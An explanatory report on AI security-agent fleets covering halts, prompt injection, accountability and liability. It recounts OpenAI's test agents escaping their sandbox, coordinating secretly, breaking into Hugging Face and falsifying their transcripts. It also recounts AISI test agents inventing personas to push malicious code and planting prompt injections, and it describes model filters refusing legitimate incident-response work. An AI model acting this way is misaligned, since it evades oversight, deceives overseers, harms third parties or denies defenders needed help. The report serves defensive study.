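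An instruction to stop doesn't remove the agents' access, so it is not enough. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that specialists from AWS and SANS Institute recommend containing an agent on four layers at once, with measures including revoking its credentials, suspending its sessions and blocking its outbound traffic. They also recommend keeping backups that can't be altered, in storage that the agents' credentials can't reach.

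Supervising a fleet is harder when its agents come from several suppliers. A company might need to use separate controls to stop Microsoft's agents, Google's and its own. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that large companies need to govern such agents together and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this. She also advises customers to find ways to test a provider's controls themselves.

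Some halts can be automatic. Claude Code stops and asks a person after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no one is available, it ends the process. That is sensible for a coding task, but a security agent that shuts down overnight leaves alerts unread.

The company with 10,000 daily alerts receives about 417 an hour. An analyst who spends four minutes on each can read 15 an hour, so keeping up without agents would take 28 analysts. A partial halt is often better than a full one: the company withdraws the agents' power to close alerts or change systems but lets them continue to search logs and recommend actions. But if an attacker may have taken control of the agents, the company should also cut off their access to the logs, because they could leak what they read.

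During a full halt, fixed rules should continue to lock stolen accounts and isolate infected machines, so they must work without the fleet. Machines the agents already isolated should stay isolated until someone checks them. Analysts can start with alerts about the most important systems and save the rest for the agents to process later. After four hours, nearly 1,700 alerts could be waiting, so the company needs its own queue if the agents don't keep one.

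An intruder might also provoke a halt to gain time, for example by making many healthy laptops look infected, so analysts should treat an unexplained halt as a possible sign of an attack. They should rehearse halts and measure how long the agents' actions continue after the order to stop, because other software may still carry out commands the agents have already sent.

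## What goes wrong when agents act?

Nobody seems to have published a well-documented case of a company's security agents isolating healthy machines, locking out staff or dismissing an alert about an attack that later did damage. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that agents are safe, because agents make these mistakes in tests, few companies have long experience of letting them contain attacks, and a company has little reason to announce that its own defences caused an outage. It may also not know that its agents wrongly dismissed an alert. The best evidence about these failures therefore comes mainly from conventional security software and from tests of agents told to attack.

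### One mistake on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a routine update that added rules for recognising malicious behaviour to its EDR software. According to the company's root cause analysis, rules of one type had 21 fields, but the software on each computer supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had caused no trouble for months because earlier rules accepted anything in the last field. One of the new rules didn't, so the software tried to read a 21st value from memory outside its limits and crashed. The software runs in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, so Windows crashed too, often again at every restart. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the update because it was also designed for 21 values.

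CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had hit 8.5 million computers by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the computers that had already crashed couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction, so staff had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. Computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again. Lawsuits, including one by Delta Air Lines, continued long after that.

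The outage shows how fast a fault can spread but not how an agent might misjudge a case, because it involved no language model and no wrong verdict about an attack. A closer precedent for misjudgement is from April 2010, when an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to wrongly identify a core Windows file as a virus and quarantine it. Many Windows XP computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection.

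A faulty shared instruction could spread through a fleet in a similar way. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. A company can likewise try a new agent instruction on 1% of alerts before applying it to the rest. But staging would not help when an ordinary software update makes healthy laptops look infected, because nobody has changed the agents. That case still calls for a fleet-wide limit on how many laptops the agents can isolate.

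Recovery should at least be easier than in 2024. EDR software normally keeps an isolated laptop connected to the security team's console, so the team can release 1,000 laptops without visiting them. This works only if the agents haven't also isolated the console or suspended the administrators who use it. A company should not give agents the authority to do either.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

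An attacker can also cause an agent to make a mistake by hiding instructions in the emails, log entries or support tickets it reads. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which words to obey. Suppose the intruder in the payroll clerk's account files a support ticket with a note telling any AI reviewer to treat the login as approved. An analyst who read the note would suspect the account, but an agent might follow it and close the alert.

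Attackers have begun to try manipulating AI security tools with planted instructions. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described a piece of malware containing instructions for any AI examining it to report that it had found no malware. The instructions didn't fool the two OpenAI models that Check Point tried, and the malware looked unfinished. Later that summer, Mayoral-Vilches and a colleague showed that a malicious web server could take over their own AI security tool by putting instructions in its replies. Their tool searches other people's systems for flaws, but a defensive agent that follows a link in a suspicious email also reads whatever the attacker's server sends.

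There seems to be no public case of an attacker using prompt injection to make a company's SOC agent close a real alert. If such an attack succeeded, the closed alert would look like thousands of others.

Defences against prompt injection have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers could make many attempts and learn from each, whereas an intruder usually can't see how a company's agent responded.

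Repetition still helps the intruder. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an intruder who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. But each blocked attempt is evidence of an intruder, since legitimate log entries rarely contain orders to an AI. A filter should therefore alert an analyst, not just delete the suspicious text and let the agent continue.

Narrow permissions prevent some of the harm, but Microsoft's triage agent can still resolve alerts, so an intruder only needs to trick it into resolving the wrong one. A filter that looks for hidden instructions wouldn't catch a fake message about a business trip, because the message contains no instructions. An agent should therefore close an alert only on evidence that the intruder couldn't have written, such as the travel office's booking.

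### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

Agents can also exceed their task without any outsider misleading them. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, and they ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part.

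The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, and OpenAI gave them access to more than a thousand transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

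Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of them had been stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained it.

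The accounts differ slightly about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had misunderstood it. OpenAI's version of the scoring didn't check the method, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

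Some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway. One hesitated over whether it had permission, then accepted a message reading "GO" from another agent as authorisation. This is close to prompt injection, except that the text came from a fellow agent with no more authority than the one that received it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few interfered with the transfer of private data.

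According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that every destructive command to the company's cloud systems ran in a mode that only simulates the result. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the incident, reports on the SANS website that Hugging Face still rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Its responders couldn't distinguish the agents' leftover test code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

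### Warnings that people saw

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. This table is based on OpenAI's two reports.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
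| 27 June | A scan of its internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

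The second row should worry any company that plans to keep a human on the loop. The monitoring tool raised an alert, and people investigated it and found the right cause, but they let the agents continue. They may have thought a scan was normal in a hacking test. Analysts could make the same mistake with a security agent, because searching widely and opening sensitive files are part of its job.

OpenAI also learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

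OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity when its monitoring system raises one of the most serious alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the incident, so the system may do less well on a different incident.

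Investigators also can't assume that an agent's record of its own work is accurate. The agents thought the scoring system would read their transcripts, and some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A company that relies on an audit trail should have separate software record what its agents do, in storage the agents can't alter.

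The 7% figure is uncertain. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, though they say the report notes any other removal that mattered to their conclusions.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

A second case later the same month involved different testers and mostly a different company's model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Incident Report* in August. The report covers 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

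Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates may overstate how often an agent would start such behaviour by itself, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also planted instructions where it expected other organisations' AI systems to read and obey them, so an agent can now come up with a prompt injection attack without a human attacker. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

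AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going outside its limits. This mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

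Its security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and gone undetected for three days.

### How much applies to defensive fleets?

Both cases came from tests of attacking skill, which differ from ordinary defensive work in several ways.

| | In the tests | In a defensive fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into something | Investigate, repair or contain |
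| Safeguards | Reduced or switched off | Normally on |
| Impossible tasks | Present by mistake | Common, for example when the necessary logs don't exist |
| Access to important systems | Agents had to obtain it | Agents often start with it |
| Contact between agents | Mostly forbidden | Often part of the design |

The first two rows are reassuring. An agent that sorts alerts has much less reason to break into another company than one that has spent days trying to exploit a program. OpenAI found that the software and instructions around public ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the ExploitGym test, but its summary doesn't include the underlying rates. If one run in ten had gone wrong without these protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one in 1,000, or ten failures in a fleet that performed 10,000 such tasks a day.

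The other rows are less reassuring. A defensive agent that ignored its limits might not need to find a security flaw, because its credentials already let it read the payroll files or suspend the accounts of people who use them. Fleets also pass work from agent to agent by design, so an agent that accepts a "GO" from any other agent could carry out an action that no person had approved. The orchestration software should check each permission itself and never rely on one agent's claim that another has it.

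Perhaps the most useful warning is what agents may do when a task is impossible. If an agent must find out who used the clerk's password but the login server keeps no records, it should be able to report that it can't tell. A company that counts such answers as failures, or keeps restarting the agent until it names someone, encourages it to guess or to look for access it shouldn't have. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely.

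Agents that validate software flaws come closest to the conditions of these tests. They attack a copy of the payslip site, and if the copy doesn't work, attacking the live site may be an easier way to finish the task. Telling the agent to leave the live site alone is worthwhile, but the company should also block the agent's machine from reaching that site.

### When the model refuses to help

The Hugging Face incident is also the clearest case of defenders losing the use of AI when they needed it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI triage flagged the intrusion by connecting signals from across the company's systems. But when responders asked leading commercial models to analyse the attackers' log, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from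 an attacker.

Hugging Face didn't name the models at first, but Forlini reports that its later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which Hugging Face says would usually take days. Because the team ran the model on its own computers, the stolen credentials in the log did not have to leave the company.

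The refusals affected a defender during a real incident, but Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost. It had unusual advantages, since it works with open models every day and owns the hardware to run them. A hospital or a payroll company might have needed days to find a suitable model and somewhere to run it.

Model refusals could disrupt an automated fleet more than a team of people. An analyst whose request is refused can rephrase it or try another model, while an agent working at night may return no findings. If the orchestration software took the lack of findings to mean the alert was harmless, it would close the alert. Refusals are most likely for the alerts that matter most, because those contain the most attack code. The software should record a refusal as an unfinished investigation and pass the alert to another model or a person.

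Lee advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before an emergency, since asking a provider for an exception may take too long. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on material from a real attacker. A company should test the backup model on commands and malware from a past incident, because tidy, invented logs would not reveal such failures.

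### When the model disappears

Customers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their requests. On 12 June 2026, after learning of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It disputed that the weakness justified the order.

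This directly affected defenders, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 three days earlier to a small group of organisations for use in defensive security. Access returned in stages, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government approved some US organisations on 26 June, two weeks after the order, and Fable 5 came back for everyone on 1 July. Anthropic was still working to restore Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

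The damage was probably limited, because few organisations could have come to depend on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Neither statement mentions an attack that succeeded because of the suspension. The same order would do far more harm to a company that had run its whole fleet on the suspended model for a year and laid off most of its analysts.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a stricter filter, which blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and passes the blocked ones to an older model, Opus 4.8. A weaker model could therefore end up doing part of a software-repair fleet's work, even though the company running the fleet had changed nothing. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but a notice helps an unattended fleet only if the orchestration software records which model did each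 job. Otherwise the company can't tell whether the weaker model is causing a rise in bad patches.

In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but it didn't withdraw any model that customers were already using. Such pauses can delay better defensive tools, but a SOC can keep using the ones it already relies on.

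A company can prepare for a suspension by keeping a second model ready, preferably one it can run itself. A modest backup might be enough for basic triage, since even a small open-weight model did as well as GPT-4.1 in the tests of AIDA. But the backup shouldn't get the main model's permissions, such as isolating laptops without human approval, until it has passed the same tests the main model did. If the company runs those tests in advance, it won't have to either use an untested agent or leave the queue unread during a suspension.

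## Who is answerable for what an agent does?

Suppose a hospital in Ghent is copying its patients' test results to a new storage system overnight. Its IT department planned the move weeks ago but didn't tell the managed security provider, an outside company that watches the hospital's network. The provider runs an agent licensed from a software vendor, which built it on an AI laboratory's model.

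At 2:40 in the morning, the agent detects thousands of files leaving a server for an unfamiliar address. It classifies this as theft with 95% confidence and proposes to isolate the server. The provider's analyst on duty has 60 seconds to object before the agent acts by itself, and two other requests are open. The analyst reads the agent's summary, finds nothing wrong with it and approves. Isolating the server prevents doctors from seeing new blood results for three hours. The hospital postpones 30 operations and loses €400,000, and one patient suffers lasting heart damage because a dangerous result reached the doctors too late.

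### Who controlled what?

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The model's training and documentation | That the model sometimes mistakes bulk copying for theft, but nothing about this hospital |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions, tools and 60-second limit | How often the agent wrongly isolates servers across all its customers |
| Provider | Which actions the agent may take, and how many analysts work at night | That one analyst often has several requests open |
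| Hospital | The copying, and whom it told | That a large transfer would look like theft |
| Hospital's security chief | The contract, and the list of servers the agent may isolate | What doctors would lose if this server went offline |
| Analyst on duty | A yes or no within 60 seconds | What the agent's summary contained |

Everyone except the analyst had weeks or months to prevent the mistake, but nobody had all the facts. The hospital knew about the copying, and the vendor knew the agent's error rate.

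Being answerable can mean having to explain what happened, deserving blame for it, paying for the harm or having the power to prevent it. In this case, each of these falls on different parties. The provider and the vendor can best explain the isolation, because they hold the agent's logs. Some blame belongs to the IT department, which told nobody about the copying, and some to whoever decided that a minute was long enough to judge a hospital server. An insurer that did nothing wrong may have to pay. The security chief could quickly prevent a repeat by taking the server off the list of machines the agent may isolate.

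Settling one of these matters can leave the others unresolved. The insurer could pay the whole €400,000 without the hospital ever learning why the agent misread the transfer. If the provider dismissed the analyst, the same agent would still be running the next night with the same 60-second limit.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what they do. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, but a learning machine forms its own, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict them. Blaming either would be unfair, and the machine can't bear blame itself. Matthias thought society had to choose between giving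 up such machines and accepting that the usual ways of assigning responsibility would sometimes fail.

His premise fits the hospital's agent fairly well. Nobody wrote a rule requiring it to isolate a server in these circumstances, and the laboratory couldn't have predicted that it would.

The argument is weaker if responsibility requires foreseeing only the kind of harm, not the particular event. The vendor could know that its agent would eventually isolate a healthy server, even if it couldn't know which one or when. If one in 200 isolations is wrong and its customers' agents carry out 1,000 a year, the vendor should expect about five mistakes a year. The people who decide which servers the agent may isolate also decide which servers those mistakes can affect.

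Other philosophers have denied that the technology itself creates the gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for such machines depends on how people choose to design, test and use them. Engineers who don't understand a system well enough to answer for it can decline to release it. Daniel Tigard argued in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) that people can still demand answers from one another and hold one another to account when the usual conditions for blame are hard to meet. Also in 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci thought the problem was real but consisted of several gaps, including one in blame and another in public explanation, so closing one would not close the rest.

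In the hospital's case, the replies are more convincing than the original argument. Blame is hard to assign mostly because so many companies were involved. Each made a small, understandable choice, and a different choice by almost any of them would have kept the server running. This "problem of many hands" is much older than AI and has practical remedies. For example, the hospital and the provider could agree in advance who must announce planned work and who must check for it.

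### The analyst who had 60 seconds

When many parties contribute to an accident, people often blame whoever touched the controls last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, the operators received much of the blame, although confusing instruments or automation had helped mislead them.

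The person closest to an automated system is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's weak safety practices. Elish warns about where blame tends to fall, but her idea is not a way to judge how much blame a person deserves.

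Companies that sell or run agents commonly promise that people will remain accountable. Brandwine's "accountability end to end" is one example. In the hospital's case, this could easily mean that the blame falls on the analyst, who had three requests open and about 20 seconds for each. Checking the agent's evidence properly might take four minutes, and phoning the hospital's IT department would take longer.

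The analyst would also have risked blame by refusing. If someone had been stealing the files, rejecting a warning with a 95% confidence score would have looked careless. Blaming people only because they guessed wrong can't help them guess better next time.

The analyst should still answer for the part of the decision they controlled. If the agent's summary had mentioned a planned transfer and the analyst had approved the isolation without reading it, the analyst would deserve some blame. But the provider should answer for the staffing, and the provider and the vendor together for the 60-second limit. The hospital's security chief is a much better person to hold accountable, because they had months to think about which servers the agent could touch. Zeltser's matrix likewise names an owner with power over the agent's permissions.

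In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that approval fatigue, in which people approve requests reflexively, undermines the accountability that approvals were meant to provide.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act appears to offer the analyst some protection. Companies that build "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation that gave one analyst 60 seconds would be complying poorly with these requirements.

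But these duties probably don't apply to the hospital's agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in certain kinds of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and digital networks, but not a hospital's ordinary computer systems. Even for the listed kinds of infrastructure, Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Some doubt remains because a recital guides how a law is interpreted but doesn't bind courts by itself. An agent that also monitored employees' behavior at work might fall under a different entry on the list.

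The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law that took effect in July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act already requires the laboratory to give vendors documentation about its model's capabilities and limits.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, is more useful here. It covers most hospitals and managed security providers of medium size or larger. Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. EU countries must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for breaches of the rules on these measures. The measures must deal with risks from suppliers, so the hospital's directors can't leave the agent entirely to the provider. If the disruption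 was serious, the hospital must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, even though no attacker was involved.

If an agent wrongly isolates a system, a regulator would want to know whether the directors had considered what the agent could disconnect and what would happen if it made a mistake. One such error doesn't prove that they broke these rules. These duties direct responsibility towards the people who set the agent's limits, whereas in a crumple zone the blame falls on the nearest operator. NIS2 works through national laws, so the directors' personal liability varies by country.

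The injured patient has a separate route to compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product, including software supplied as an online service. Someone who suffers physical injury from a defective product can claim against the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The patient could claim against the vendor, and perhaps also against the laboratory if the model counts as a defective component. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

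Proving the defect would be the hard part. A product is legally defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Every detection tool sometimes raises false alarms, and the vendor's lawyer would argue that one mistake in 200 is normal. The patient's lawyer would reply that people are entitled to expect an agent to check for planned work before it disconnects a hospital server.

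The directive applies only to products that reached the market or entered service after 9 December 2026. Many agents in use that month therefore fall under its 1985 predecessor, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The hospital also can't use the new directive to recover its own €400,000, because only individuals can claim compensation under it.

### Can a company blame the agent?

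If the case had happened in California, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316 and in force since January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that an independent force broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm. The concern, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, was that an autonomous AI system could look like such a force.

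The statute therefore prevents one practical use of Matthias's argument, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The patient must still show that a defendant was careless or that the product was defective. Defendants may dispute what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a legal commentary, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

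Defendants may also present evidence that somebody else was at fault. The law would stop the vendor from saying "the agent did it", but the vendor could still argue that the hospital should have announced the copying or that the analyst should have objected. In a lawsuit between companies, lawyers would want to use the analyst's recorded approval to blame the analyst, the person closest to the agent.

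### When the agent leaves its owner's network

Isolating the machines was probably not a computer crime, because the hospital had authorised the provider to disconnect them. Suppose instead that the agent traced the files to another company's storage system, found a working password in one of the files and used it to delete the copies. That company never gave the provider permission to change anything on its system.

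Laws against computer misuse mostly require proof that a person acted intentionally or knowingly. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised, and this applies even to its offence of recklessly impairing a computer. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems also covers intentional acts. An analyst who ordered the agent to delete the files could commit an offence by using it, as with any other tool. If nobody ordered or expected the deletion, prosecutors would struggle to find anyone who had the required intent or knowledge.

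This is close to a real responsibility gap, but mainly in criminal law. The storage company could still sue the provider for negligence, especially if the provider had let the agent's machine connect to any address. A provider that had seen its agents do this before and kept running them would be in a worse position. Whether that knowledge could amount to criminal intent is unsettled. OpenAI's agents raised the same difficulty at Hugging Face.

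National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published in October 2026. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. Deleting another company's files would probably qualify, but isolating the hospital's server would not, because that agent made a mistake while acting within its permissions.

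The definition also leaves out actions an attacker caused through prompt injection, because it counts those as instructed. That makes sense for classifying incidents, but the storage company would lose its files either way. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

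### How contracts divide the bill

The European Commission proposed special rules for negligence claims about AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025. How much of its own losses the hospital can recover therefore depends on national law and, above all, on its contract with the provider. Such contracts often cap what the supplier must pay, for example at one year's fees. The next table uses invented caps and assumes that each company pays its customer the full cap, so the provider pays the hospital €120,000, the vendor pays the provider €30,000, and the laboratory pays the vendor €2,000.

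| Party | Pays its customer | Recovers from its supplier | Final share of the €400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | – | €120,000 | €280,000 |
| Provider | €120,000 | €30,000 | €90,000 |
| Vendor | €30,000 | €2,000 | €28,000 |
| Laboratory | €2,000 | – | €2,000 |

The hospital bears 70% of the loss, even though the vendor controlled the agent's design. The vendor could have added a check for planned work at the lowest cost, but it bears only 7% of the loss and so has little financial reason to add one. A hospital with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher liability cap for damage from wrongful containment, but the provider would probably charge more for it.

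The lawsuits over CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update show how far a customer's loss may exceed what the vendor owes. Delta Air Lines says the outage cost it about $500 million and forced it to cancel more than 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). In Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), a lawyer for CrowdStrike puts the company's liability at less than $10 million. If he is right, Delta will recover at most 2% of its claimed loss.

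Delta's best hope is to prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, meaning more than ordinarily careless, because courts often refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence. In May 2025, a judge in the US state of Georgia allowed Delta to try to prove this, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports. The ruling did not decide who was right. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, the judge dismissed one of Delta's fraud claims, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. The suit was still under way in January 2026.

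The hospital would find gross negligence even harder to prove. CrowdStrike sent the same faulty update to millions of machines, and its critics can ask why its tests didn't catch the fault. An agent's misjudgment of one unusual transfer looks more like an ordinary error, unless the hospital can show that the vendor knew about a pattern of such errors and ignored it. Caps may therefore limit what vendors owe for their agents' most typical mistakes.

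People further from the contract have done no better against CrowdStrike. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reports that a federal judge dismissed the passengers' suit because a law deregulating airlines overrode their claims. The passengers appealed. The same judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026. Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that another judge that month allowed Delta's customers to pursue some claims against the airline over their disrupted travel. Patients wouldn't face the airline law, but they too would probably start with a claim against the organisation they dealt with directly, the hospital.

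Insurance can fill part of the gap, but insurers sometimes dispute claims. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that an insurer is refusing to pay United Airlines for losses from the outage, arguing that others have already fully compensated the airline. Before letting agents isolate servers, a hospital should ask its insurer whether the policy covers an outage that its own defences caused.

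### The records an investigation needs

Each of these claims depends on someone being able to reconstruct what happened. If the agent had used the analyst's login, the hospital's records would show only that the analyst isolated the server, whether or not the agent had asked first. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax rules out borrowed logins for this reason and recommends that every agent have its own identity. When an agent acts for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and that person are allowed to do.

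The hospital's investigators would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity, with the versions of its model and instructions | Whether a recent change caused the mistake |
| Chain of delegated authority | Who allowed the agent to isolate this server, and whether the permission was still valid |
| Inputs | Whether the agent looked at the hospital's calendar of planned work |
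| Actions | Which command disconnected the server, and when |
| Approval | What the analyst saw, for how long, and how many other requests were open |

It is easy to lose track of who authorised an action when the authority passes between companies. The hospital authorised the provider, the provider authorised the agent, and the agent may have passed part of the job to a sub-agent. If each company records only its own step, investigators may find that every login was valid but be unable to show that anyone had authorised the isolation.

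The record of the approval matters most to the analyst. An ordinary log would contain a name and the word "approved". A fuller log would show that the analyst had three open requests, a 60-second limit and a summary that didn't mention the planned copying. It would also expose an analyst who approved every request within two seconds on a quiet night, so the provider shouldn't keep only the parts that help its own case.

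In February 2026, NIST asked for advice on how to identify agents and tie their actions to a person's authorisation, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists security agents as a possible case to study and notes that they carry a higher risk because security data is sensitive. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software into a system. Someone who steals an agent's token can break into a system and make it look as if the agent did it.

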